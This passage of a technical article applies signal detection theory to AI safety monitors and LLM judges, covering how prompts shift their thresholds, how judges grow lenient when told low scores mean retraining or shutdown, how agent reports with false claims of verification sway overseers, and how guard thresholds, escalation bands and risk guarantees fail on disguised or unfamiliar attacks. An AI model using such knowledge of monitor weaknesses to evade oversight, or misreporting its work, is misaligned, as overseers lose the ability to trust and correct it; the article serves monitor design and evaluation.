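If only the monitor's criterion has shifted, the hit rate and false-alarm rate should rise or fall together, the old and new pairs of rates should lie on the same ROC curve, and verdicts should change in only one direction, apart from randomness in the replies. With 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, the stricter prompt in the example should add 16 hits and 120 false alarms and still flag everything the old prompt flagged. If it flagged 160 new cases and stopped flagging 24 others, d′ could be the same, but the monitor would have changed its ranking of some cases. Counting changes in both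 directions is therefore a more demanding test of a pure criterion shift than comparing d′.

### System prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how system prompts affect refusals. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had vague prompts, explicit prompts, and explicit prompts with a rule for uncertain cases. With each system prompt, ten open models responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from the HarmBench and XSTest benchmarks.

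After accounting for the other factors, the prompt family explained 29% of the variance in the criterion, c, and 8% of the variance in d′. The average c was 0.55 with the "answer" prompts and 0.30 with the "refuse" prompts, and all 13 models in the study had a lower c with the "refuse" prompts. At a d′ of 2.4, that drop in c raises the hit rate from 74% to 82% and the false-alarm rate from 4% to 7%.

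Clearer prompts had a similar effect. The criterion c fell from 0.51 with a vague prompt to 0.44 with an explicit one and 0.36 with an explicit one that included a fallback rule, while d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The choice of model affected discrimination far more, with d′ ranging from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten open models.

Some of the small differences in d′ may come from the scoring. The "clarify" prompts lowered d′ to 2.28, compared with 2.46 for the "answer" prompts, but the "clarify" prompts also made models ask more questions, and a question about a harmful request counted as a failure to refuse. The evidence on the newest models is limited because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 requests.

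*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) studies a task closer to monitoring, because its models judged whether content was safe. When a lenient policy replaced a strict one, the judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts. At least 99% of these changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected if the threshold had moved. However, a policy also defines what counts as harmful, so the correct answer may differ between the two policies, and d′ computed from one set of labels would be misleading.

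The same judges changed 6% to 9% of their verdicts when an exception moved within the policy but kept its meaning. An operator who tests a stricter prompt should therefore also test a rewording that shouldn't matter, to see how many verdicts change anyway.

### Reports of careful work

AI agents often deliver their work with an account of the steps they took. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two rival predictions about how a detailed account affects an overseer, a model that checks the work. The overseer might check less carefully, which would lower d′ and the hit rate, or it might flag work more readily, which would lower c and raise the false-alarm rate.

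Five models judged restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, and rejecting a flawed recommendation counted as a hit. Each flawed recommendation violated one of the user's criteria, and one of the reviews on display always revealed the violation. Chen and colleagues varied two things: the account, from none to an eight-step report that claimed to have checked the violated criterion, and whether each review had a label naming the restaurant it described. They analyzed 4,551 judgments, about half of them without these labels. The pooled results for the unlabeled reviews were:

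| Account of the work | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a false claim of verification | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers rejected more correct work and clearly did not become less vigilant, at least when the contrary evidence was plainly visible. The false-alarm rate rose most for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 58% to 96%, and least for the two Claude Opus models, by 8 and 11 percentage points.

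This is less clearly a pure criterion shift than Chen and colleagues suggest, because the hit rates are so close to 100%. The d′ of 2.66 for detailed accounts depends on the log-linear correction, which turns 285 hits out of 285 into a rate of 0.998. With ten times as many judgments and still no misses, the same correction would give a d′ of 3.3. A true miss rate of 1% could also produce 285 hits in a row, and d′ would then be about 2.1.

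Qwen3-Next-80B rejected all the flawed recommendations both with no account and with the longest one. The d′ calculated from its published rates fell from 2.19 to 0.67, but this doesn't show that its discrimination got worse. If only its criterion had shifted, raising the false-alarm rate to 96%, the expected hit rate would be above 99.99%, and 57 judgments per condition are too few to distinguish that from 99%. Using flawed recommendations that are harder to spot would keep the hit rate below 100% and make it possible to test whether discrimination changed.

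### Judges who know what is at stake

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told LLM judges what would follow from their verdicts. Three judges labeled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral, one added that models with low scores would be retrained, one that they would be shut down, and one that models with high scores would reach millions of users.

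Gupta and colleagues report changes in the share of "unsafe" verdicts but not d′ or c. Both can be calculated from the published rates on the two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. The table counts jailbroken and subtly harmful responses as harmful, and policy-compliant answers and refusals as harmless:

| Judge | Prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Neutral | 0.66 | 0.030 | 2.30 | 0.73 |
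| | Retraining | 0.64 | 0.025 | 2.32 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Neutral | 0.53 | 0.036 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| | Retraining | 0.49 | 0.024 | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Neutral | 0.61 | 0.055 | 1.87 | 0.66 |
| | Retraining | 0.57 | 0.040 | 1.93 | 0.78 |

All three judges became slightly more lenient when low scores meant retraining, and d′ changed by less than its standard error of about 0.1. This is consistent with a small criterion shift. Hit rates are low mainly because many of the subtly harmful responses are ambiguous.

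The other two warnings had less consistent effects. Across all three warnings, the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. The largest drop on these benchmarks was from 33% to 23%, for DeepSeek-R1-32B on subtly harmful HarmBench responses with the warning that high scores meant wide deployment. With the same warning, its share rose from 35% to 37% on subtly harmful WildGuard responses.

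Gupta and colleagues also searched the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-32B for signs that the model had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. This is surprising because the search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which could easily come up in reasoning about harmful requests. The search may have failed, which is worth checking before concluding that the reasoning hides the bias.

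### A scale with a fixed zero

The midpoint from which c is measured depends on the test set. If a tester replaces the harmless cases with harmless ones that look more suspicious, the midpoint moves and c changes, even if the monitor would treat any given case as before. Values of c from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built a test called FlipAct to get around this. It asks whether using a tool is wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule computes how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal, on a scale from −3 to +3. The humidifier scores +2 in the dry room, and an industrial dehumidifier scores −3. The right answer is yes if the score *u* is above zero. For each model, Dong and colleagues then fit

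P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp[−a(u − τ)]),

where the slope a measures sensitivity and τ is the score at which the model says yes half the time. A positive τ means the model is too reluctant to act.

Of the 21 models without reasoning whose τ was well determined, 18 were too reluctant to say yes. The exact τ values mean little, because 9 of the 21 said yes to fewer than half of the questions at every score, so their τ had to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. Models' answers also depended on whether a tool helped, but hardly on how much it helped.

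Part of the reluctance was only a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues separated this preference from real reluctance by also asking reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. A preference for "no" makes a model look reluctant on the original question and eager on the reversed one, while real reluctance to act appears on both. For 4 of 16 models, the preference for "no" explained nearly all of the apparent reluctance. A tester can do the same with a monitor by asking in one run whether a case is harmful and in another whether it is harmless. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu swapped the option letters and found a similar preference for one letter.

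Dong and colleagues then tried to move the criterion without affecting sensitivity. They added a vector to a model's internal activations that made it readier to act, and trained the original model to imitate this altered copy. For comparison, they trained the same model on the correct answers:

| Model | Slope a: before / imitation / answers | τ: before / imitation / answers | Accuracy: before / imitation / answers |
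|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 / 0.55 / 1.09 | 2.33 / −2.11 / −0.02 | 0.60 / 0.64 / 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / 0.73 / 1.22 | 1.88 / 0.86 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.70 / 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 / 0.35 / 1.56 | 2.17 / 0.30 / −0.41 | 0.59 / 0.61 / 0.83 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 / 0.42 / 1.16 | 3.47 / 0.19 / 0.08 | 0.59 / 0.62 / 0.79 |

Imitation moved τ a long way and left the slope about the same, although the data don't rule out a real change in slope for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-24B. Training on the answers improved the slope and also moved τ toward zero. It raised accuracy far more than imitation did, but the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

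The shift in criterion did carry over to six other benchmarks, where the imitating models became readier to act in all 23 combinations that Dong and colleagues scored. The AUC changed by less than 0.02 on the five benchmarks where they could calculate it from the answer probabilities. This is the best evidence for a pure criterion shift in any of these studies, because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on equal variances. A tester with access to token probabilities can check a new monitor prompt in the same way.

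The shift raised balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, by up to six points when a model had been flagging too rarely. When a model had been flagging too often, the same shift usually lowered balanced accuracy by up to four points, and in one case by about ten.

### Temperature and unequal variances

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a high temperature makes unlikely words more probable. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli tested whether temperature works like a payoff, shifting the criterion without changing discrimination. In this preregistered study, he had three models answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials, and used the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the evidence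 that it was right.

As the temperature increased from 0.1 to 2.0, the AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146, depending on the model and dataset, and the criterion became less lenient. The AUC rose even though the models didn't become more knowledgeable. On trivia questions, the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3-8B fell from 59% to 34% while its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86. A higher temperature changes the answers themselves, so the models had a different set of right and wrong answers to tell apart at each setting.

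These results concern factual answers, and a monitor that replies with one word should behave differently. Raising the sampling temperature makes its verdict more random but, like temperature scaling, leaves the order of the cases unchanged. A case with a 90% chance of an "unsafe" verdict at temperature 1 has a 75% chance at temperature 2. A higher temperature would therefore lower the d′ of the verdicts and leave the AUC of the token probabilities unchanged. If the monitor reasons first, temperature also changes the reasoning, which may change the ranking.

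Cacioli also measured the slopes of the z-ROCs, which ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, although one passage of the paper gives 0.87 as the upper end. Because the slopes were below 1, the evidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones. The two instruction-tuned models had lower slopes than the base model. Scoring errors may have affected these numbers, because a manual check found that the scoring program had marked many correct answers wrong.

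Slopes this far below 1 would undermine the comparison of d′ before and after a prompt change. If only the threshold moves along a z-ROC with slope s, then

change in d′ = (s − 1) × change in z(FA).

Suppose the monitor with a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 15% has a slope of 0.57. Moving its threshold until the false-alarm rate is 27% would raise the hit rate to 90% but lower d′ from 2.07 to 1.89. The monitor would seem worse, although it had only become stricter. The new prompt would be a real improvement, because its hit rate is 93% at the same 27% false-alarm rate. Its d_a, which allows for unequal variances, is 2.24, up from 2.00.

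Memory researchers know this problem well. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein report in *Empirical Recognition Memory Data Reveal Type-I Error Rates of Different Sensitivity Measures* that all the commonly used measures of sensitivity were confounded with bias in simulations. Because no study described here measured z-ROC slopes for a safety monitor, a tester should check the new prompt's verdict point against the old prompt's rating curve instead of relying on d′ alone.

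### Did the threshold move, or the evidence?

The monitor's threshold may not have moved even if d′ is constant and c has clearly changed. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, explain this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow tails at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. A person judges whether a line is long (7 cm) or short (5 cm), and says "long" if it looks longer than 6 cm. The perceived length varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm.

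Suppose the tails make every line look 0.8 cm longer. The person now calls 93% of long lines and 43% of short lines "long". If the lines looked normal but the person lowered the threshold from 6 to 5.2 cm, the rates would be the same. In both cases d′ is 1.67 and c is −0.67. The rates depend only on the difference between the evidence and the threshold, so adding a constant to all the evidence has the same effect as subtracting it from the threshold.

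A prompt can make a monitor flag more cases by lowering its threshold or by raising its estimate of how likely each case is to be harmful. "Flag the case if you have any doubt" is an instruction to lower the threshold. "One request in five on this service is malicious" is a reason to raise the estimates. If those estimates were previously based on a rate of 1%, the new rate should add about 3.2 to the log-odds of harm for every case. The monitor would then flag more cases at the same threshold.

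The overseers' stated reasons suggest that their criterion shifted partly because they lacked evidence. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, about 60% of the reasons for rejecting correct work were that the overseer couldn't match a review to a restaurant. Adding the names eliminated this reason and cut Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate with the longest account from 96% to 65%. Chen and colleagues treat this as a change in the criterion, c, from −2.05 to −1.38, although the names gave the overseer information it had lacked.

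An operator who only needs the error rates under a fixed prompt can ignore whether the evidence or the threshold shifted. The difference matters to an operator who also uses the monitor's stated probability, which should change when the evidence shifts but not when only the threshold does.

Witt and colleagues say that c reflects only the decision if the manipulation can't affect the noise distribution, as when one kind of trial contains no stimulus. Monitors can't be tested that way, because a harmless request is still text, and a prompt can make it look suspicious. Their rule also needs a qualification, because the better monitor in the opening table had a lower c even though its threshold and harmless cases hadn't changed.

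Other designs are more useful for monitors:

- The tester asks for the probability of harm in a separate call under each prompt. If the evidence shifted, the same cases should get higher probabilities. If the threshold moved, the probabilities should stay the same, and the monitor should start flagging cases at a lower probability.
- The tester asks for the probability first and gives the instruction about strictness only afterwards. The instruction then can't influence the probability, so any change in the verdicts must come from the decision.
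- The tester asks the question in both directions, as in FlipAct, to remove a preference for one answer word.

In the first design, a monitor may raise its stated probability merely to match a stricter verdict, which would look like a shift in evidence. The second design avoids this problem but changes the order in which the monitor normally receives its instructions.

### A threshold that varies

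So far the threshold has been the same for every case. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009), in *Signal detection with criterion noise*, consider what happens if it varies from trial to trial. If the threshold has a standard deviation of σ_c, measured in the same units as the evidence, its variance adds to that of the evidence:

measured d′ = d′/√(1 + σ_c²).

With a true d′ of 2.31 and a σ_c of 0.5, the measured d′ is 2.07. A clearer prompt that made the threshold completely steady would raise the measured d′ to 2.31, although the monitor would be no better at recognizing harm. The operator would still get fewer misses and fewer false alarms. But this gain comes from consistency, and applying a fixed threshold to the monitor's score might achieve the same.

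Repeating each case doesn't separate the two kinds of variation, because both the evidence and the threshold may differ between calls. Judging cases in groups could separate them. Suppose the monitor gives a single verdict on four requests that are either all harmful or all harmless. If it averages the evidence, the variance of the evidence falls to a quarter, while the threshold varies as much as before. Starting from the same single-case d′ of 2.07, the monitor with the varying threshold would reach a d′ of 3.3, and one with a steady threshold would reach 4.1. With unbiased thresholds, their error rates would be about 5% and 2%. The test depends on whether the monitor averages, since one that reacts only to the most suspicious request would give a different result.

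### Should verdicts or stated numbers move more?

A prompt that changes only how strict the monitor should be ought to change its verdicts and leave its stated probabilities alone. A prompt that provides information about the cases ought to change both:

| Addition to the prompt | Stated probability of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Flag the case if you have any doubt." | Should stay the same | Should become stricter |
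| "A missed attack costs 100 times as much as a false alarm." | Should stay the same | Should become stricter |
| "One request in five on this service is malicious." | Should rise if the monitor had assumed less | Should become stricter |

None of the studies compared verdicts and stated probabilities of harm under strict and lenient prompts, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In an exploratory test, Cacioli gave two models a prompt that asked for caution. They refused to answer 8% and 11% of the questions, but the criterion measured from the log-probabilities of their answers moved by at most 0.11. The prompt changed the models' behavior more than it shifted their scores. It also lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25, so its effect wasn't limited to the criterion.

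The overseers' confidence ratings suggest that one model may have changed more than its threshold. If only the threshold moves, the newly rejected work should be borderline, and confidence in those verdicts should be low. Gemma-3-27B fits this pattern, with an average confidence of 76 when it wrongly rejected work and 91 when it correctly accepted it. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the averages were 94.4 and 94.9. Its suspicion may have affected its assessment of the evidence as well as its threshold, or it may simply rate nearly everything around 95, as many models do.

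An operator can test this on a few hundred harmless cases by asking the monitor for verdicts and probabilities in separate calls under both prompts. Suppose the new prompt raises the false-alarm rate of the verdicts from 15% to 27%, but the share of harmless cases with a stated probability above 0.5 rises only from 15% to 17%. The operator could then keep the same threshold on the stated probability when the wording about strictness changes. If that share also rises to 27%, the operator has to set the threshold again after every such change.

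## Where should the lines between allow, warn and block be drawn?

The best place for the lines depends on what each kind of mistake costs and on how common harm is. Take an operator with these costs, in arbitrary units:

| | Allow | Warn | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful case | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmless case | 0 | 1 | 10 |

A warning prevents four-fifths of the damage here, because most users who see it stop. If a case has a probability p of being harmful, the average costs are:

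- allow: 100p
- warn: 20p + (1 − p) = 1 + 19p
- block: 10(1 − p) = 10 − 10p

Warning has a lower expected loss than allowing if 1 + 19p < 100p, which means p > 1/81, or about 1.2%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than warning if 10 − 10p < 1 + 19p, which means p > 9/29, or about 31%. The operator should therefore allow a case if p is below about 1.2%, warn if it is between 1.2% and 31%, and block if it is above 31%.

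Without the option to warn, there would be a single line between allow and block, at 1/11, or about 9%. The operator should use that single line if users ignore so many warnings that a harmful case with a warning still carries a loss of 90 or more, because warning would then never have the lowest expected loss.

### Verdict names are only ratings

These lines apply to the actual chance of harm, which depends on prevalence as well as on the verdict. The monitor whose ROC points came from its three verdicts blocks 60% of harmful and 3% of harmless cases, and warns on 25% and 12%. If 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 cases divide like this:

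| Verdict | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Chance of harm | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 6 | 300 | 2.0% | Warn |
| Warn | 2.5 | 1,199 | 0.2% | Allow |
| Allow | 1.5 | 8,491 | 0.02% | Allow |

Under these costs, a "block" verdict should trigger a warning and a "warn" verdict should let the case through. Taking the verdicts literally would cost about 4,400 units per 10,000 cases, mostly from blocking harmless ones. Having no monitor would cost 1,000, and the actions in the last column would cost about 820.

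The operator should therefore treat the verdict names as ratings and decide separately which action each one triggers. A general form of the rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is a verdict's share of the harmful cases divided by its share of the harmless ones. If π is the prevalence, a stricter action is cheaper than a milder one when

likelihood ratio > (1 − π)/π × (extra cost for a harmless case)/(saving for a harmful case).

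Warning instead of allowing increases the loss by 1 for a harmless case and reduces it by 80 for a harmful one. If 1 in 1,000 cases is harmful, a warning is justified only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 999 × 1/80 ≈ 12.5. Blocking instead of warning increases the loss by a further 9 for a harmless case and reduces it by a further 20 for a harmful one, so the ratio must exceed 999 × 9/20 ≈ 450. The monitor's ratios are 20 for "block", 2.1 for "warn" and 0.18 for "allow", so only a "block" rating justifies a warning, and no rating justifies blocking.

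For this monitor and these losses, the labels "allow", "warn" and "block" match the actions with the lowest expected loss only if between 2.2% and 6.6% of cases are harmful. On the test set, a sixth of the cases were harmful, and even a case labeled "allow" had a 3.4% chance of being harmful, which is high enough to justify a warning.

A stated probability needs the same adjustment. Suppose a monitor is well calibrated on that test set and gives a case an 80% chance of harm, which is odds of 4 to 1. Before any report is seen, the odds of harm are 1 to 5 on the test set but 1 to 999 in use, about 200 times lower. Dividing the monitor's odds by 200 gives 0.02, or a 2% chance of harm, the same as after "block" in the table.

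The rule also lets us calculate how much a coarse report adds to the cost. When the monitor added its confidence to the verdict, the likelihood ratio was 43.5 for "unsafe" with high confidence and 8.3 for "unsafe" with medium confidence. Both levels had been "block" before. Warning only on the higher level lowers the cost from 820 to about 750, because the operator no longer warns on 200 harmless cases to catch fewer than two harmful ones.

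### Why recall at a low false-alarm rate matters more than AUC

The likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve, so the operator can use the rule to find which part of the curve to use. On the smooth equal-variance curve for this monitor, the slope is 12.5 at a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, where the hit rate is 43%. The slope reaches 450 only at a false-alarm rate of about 3 in 100,000, where the monitor catches 3% of harmful cases. False-alarm rates above 1.2% are irrelevant to this operator, but they make up nearly 99% of the range over which AUC averages.

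Two monitors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of harmful cases at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose one monitor recognizes 40% of harmful cases with certainty and scores everything else at random. Its AUC is 0.70, and it catches about 41% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. A monitor with normally distributed evidence and the same AUC catches 6% at that rate. Developers who plan to deploy a monitor therefore usually report its recall at a fixed, low false-alarm rate.

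In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used costs more directly to set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold to minimize a weighted average of the probe's error rates on validation data, with a weight of 5 for misses and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. This average is lowest where the likelihood ratio is 50/5 = 10, close to the 12.5 in the example. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, these weights imply that a miss costs about 100 times as much as a false alarm.

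When Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, the false-alarm rate of their selected probe fell from 0.7% to 0.2% on ordinary traffic. Its miss rate rose from 9% to 17% on short attack requests and from 42% to 70% on attacks that another model had disguised. Part of this difference may arise because the team also used the weights to choose among 100 training runs. The team tried hard limits on the false-alarm rate too, but found the resulting measure confusing because it jumped at the limit. A hard limit still makes sense for an operator whose reviewers can check only a fixed number of cases a day.

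### Thresholds with guarantees

A threshold that keeps the error rate within a limit on a few hundred labeled cases may not do so on new ones, partly because the operator picked the threshold that looked best on those cases. Risk-control methods add a safety margin to account for this. They differ in which error they limit and how strong the guarantee is.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) limit false alarms while a model is still writing. A separate model scores the safety of the text so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They calibrate the threshold on whole sequences instead of single steps. This matters because a 1% false-alarm rate per message would grow to 18% over 20 messages if the errors were independent.

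Their first method, conformal risk control, picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(false alarms + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit,

where n is the number of harmless calibration cases. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold may produce at most nine false alarms. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. For any particular set it is weaker than it sounds. With a continuous score, about 46% of sets would give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 1%, though usually not by much.

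The second method keeps the true false-alarm rate within the limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. An exact binomial bound would then permit only five false alarms in 1,000, so the monitor catches fewer harmful cases. This method is better when exceeding the limit even once would have serious consequences.

In the tests on harmful content, false alarms stayed under control, but the hit rate depended on the score. It was close to 100% on the FineHarm dataset, with a scoring model trained specially for it. It stayed below 80% on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, with Llama Guard as the scoring model. A guarantee on false alarms therefore doesn't by itself make a monitor useful, because a threshold that never raises an alarm would also satisfy it.

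Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, limit a different error, the share of harmful cases among those the system allows. They tested guard models and "System One" models, which return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text, on four safety datasets and two document-filtering tasks. Their method, Learn Then Test, works in three steps:

1. Fix a list of thresholds and the order for testing them before looking at the calibration data.
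2. For each threshold, count the allowed cases and the harmful ones among them. Compute the probability of seeing so few harmful cases if the true share were exactly at the budget.
3. Continue while this probability is at most 10%, stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the one that allows the most cases among those that passed.

With probability at least 90%, no threshold that passes has a true share above the budget. If none passes, the system blocks everything.

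Messoudi and Mansar compared this with two simpler rules on 47 model-dataset combinations and six budgets from 5% to 50%. The naive rule sets the threshold equal to the budget, as if the scores were perfectly calibrated. The empirical rule picks the threshold that performs best on the calibration data and adds no margin.

| Rule | Settings with a measurable result (of 282) | Over budget on test data | Average excess (percentage points) |
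|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 |

The naive rule fails because calibration varies so much between datasets. At a 15% budget, 13% of the cases allowed using GPT-6-Luna's scores were harmful on WildGuardMix, compared with 43% on Aegis. For the same reason, an operator shouldn't apply the 1.2% and 31% lines to a raw score.

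The guarantee is often unavailable. At a 5% budget, only 10 of the 47 combinations (21%) had a threshold that passed. A 5% budget requires at least 45 allowed calibration cases, and a 1.2% budget at least 186, even if none of those cases is harmful.

The harmful share among allowed cases also depends heavily on prevalence, and between 44% and 67% of the cases in these test sets were harmful. On WildGuardMix with a 15% budget, 12.8% of the cases allowed at the certified threshold for a model called Jev were harmful, which corresponds to a miss rate of about 18%. If only 1 in 1,000 cases were harmful, the same threshold would bring that share down to 0.02%. But even allowing every case would leave the share at 0.1%, so any threshold would meet a 5% budget. An operator facing rare harm should limit the miss rate or the false-alarm rate instead.

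### When the monitor returns only a verdict

An operator whose monitor returns only "allow" or "block" has no score to threshold, but can still choose among prompts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to look for the prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs while missing no more than a chosen share of attacks. The first writes 20 prompts, tests them all on held-out cases, and corrects for the number of tests. The second keeps rewriting prompts in response to the results, but limits how much information the search gets from the held-out cases.

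With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the results on BIPIA, a set of documents with and without hidden instructions, were:

| Limit on misses | Miss rate on test data | False-alarm rate on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% |

These prompts came from the rewriting search. None of the 20 prompts in the fixed set passed at the 10% or 20% limit. The miss rates stayed within their limits, but even at the lowest false-alarm rate, the monitor would raise about 1,100 false alarms a day for the agent that takes 10,000 actions. On a second, easier dataset, the false-alarm rates were between 0% and 6%. So the method controls misses, but it can't strictly limit false alarms if no prompt discriminates well enough.

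### What fails when the data shift

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If only the prevalence of harmful cases changes, limits on the false-alarm and miss rates still hold, but a limit on the share of allowed cases that are harmful does not. New kinds of requests or attacks, or an update to the monitor, can break any of the guarantees. Jawad and colleagues note that their certificate doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the monitor.

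A threshold calibrated on one dataset can often miss its error target on another. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested this on tasks such as extracting information and answering questions. The error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets. In all 16, the model's ordinary error rate was already above the target, so the threshold had to reduce it.

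*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of tool calls by AI agents, found that fixed thresholds exceeded their budgets more as the data moved further from the calibration set. It suggests measuring this distance on recent cases and recalibrating before it grows large enough for the old threshold to fail. Recalibrating after every small change would reduce the number of useful actions the system permits. With tools that weren't in the calibration data, a single fixed threshold stayed within budget in 14 of 24 conditions, and separate thresholds for different roles did so in 19.

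False alarms are much easier to track than misses. If 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, the share of all traffic that a monitor flags is within 0.1 percentage points of its false-alarm rate, so the operator can estimate that rate without labels. Tracking the miss rate requires fresh harmful cases, which are rare in ordinary traffic and may differ from the next attack.

### Sending the uncertain middle to a second model

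An operator can send doubtful cases to a slower, better model before choosing an action. The costs determine which cases to send. Suppose a second check costs 2 units and is always right. It is worthwhile when the lowest expected cost of acting immediately is more than 2 units, which under the costs above means a chance of harm between 5% and 80%. The operator would then allow below 1.2%, warn from 1.2% to 5%, check from 5% to 80%, and block above 80%.

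GuardChain, the jailbreak detector that Majhi, Gupta and colleagues present in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2026), uses a simpler band. A list of text patterns settles some cases first, and a small classifier that needs little compute scores the rest. The system blocks cases that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35, and sends those in between to a language model with 130 million parameters.

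On attacks from familiar sources, only 1.9% of cases reached the language model, but the full system's F1 score was 0.911, compared with 0.968 for the lightweight classifier alone. Most of the loss had already appeared when Majhi and colleagues put the text patterns in front of the classifier, so the patterns are the likely cause.

The band failed more seriously on attacks from five unfamiliar sources. The first classifier rated 72% of the attacks as harmless with high confidence, so they never reached the second model. Escalating 20% of cases raised the F1 score from 0.435 to 0.573, while the second model alone scored 0.981. Narrowing the band to 0.05 on either side of 0.5 lowered the system's score to 0.478.

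The second model's score overstates its performance, because 97% of these test cases were attacks and a model that flagged everything would score 0.985. The published precision and recall imply that the model flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. It may also have seen attacks from the same sources in training. The problem with the band remains, because an escalation rule can only catch the first classifier's errors when that classifier is unsure.

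Kramár and colleagues had more success with a similar design. They chose both cutoffs to minimize the weighted error, without requiring them to be symmetric around a midpoint. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty intervals were wide. As with human review, the operator should send a random sample of the confident "allow" cases to the second model.

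### Can the operator simply tell the monitor the threshold?

A convenient way to set the line would be to write "block only if the chance of harm is above 31%" in the prompt and let the monitor apply it. Smolin and Wilder included decisions with instructed thresholds among their sixteen answers, but two other studies tested directly whether models obey such instructions. Both used questions that the model could answer or abstain from answering.

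Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty λ for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c gains by answering if c − (1 − c)λ > 0, so it should answer only if

c > λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%, and with a penalty of 100, it is 99%. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

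The models' stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty, which is right, since confidence shouldn't depend on the penalty. Wang and colleagues could therefore apply the formula to the stated confidence themselves. On a very difficult set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average normalized score from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5-mini and from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash. But even with the formula, all ten models scored below zero, which is what a model that always abstained would have scored. Their stated confidence was much too high, so too many wrong answers still passed the correct threshold.

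Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of a stated threshold from the effect of the surrounding words. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold t. Some prompts also had a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". In 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average results were:

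| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained, without the extra line | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Abstained, with the extra line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line about the format raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, while changing the threshold had almost no effect on it. Someone who tested only the prompt with that line, at t = 0.9, might have concluded that the models were following a strict threshold.

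Moon also looked for individual decisions that no fixed belief could explain. A model that abstains at one threshold should also abstain on the same question at every higher threshold. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model broke it on 40%.

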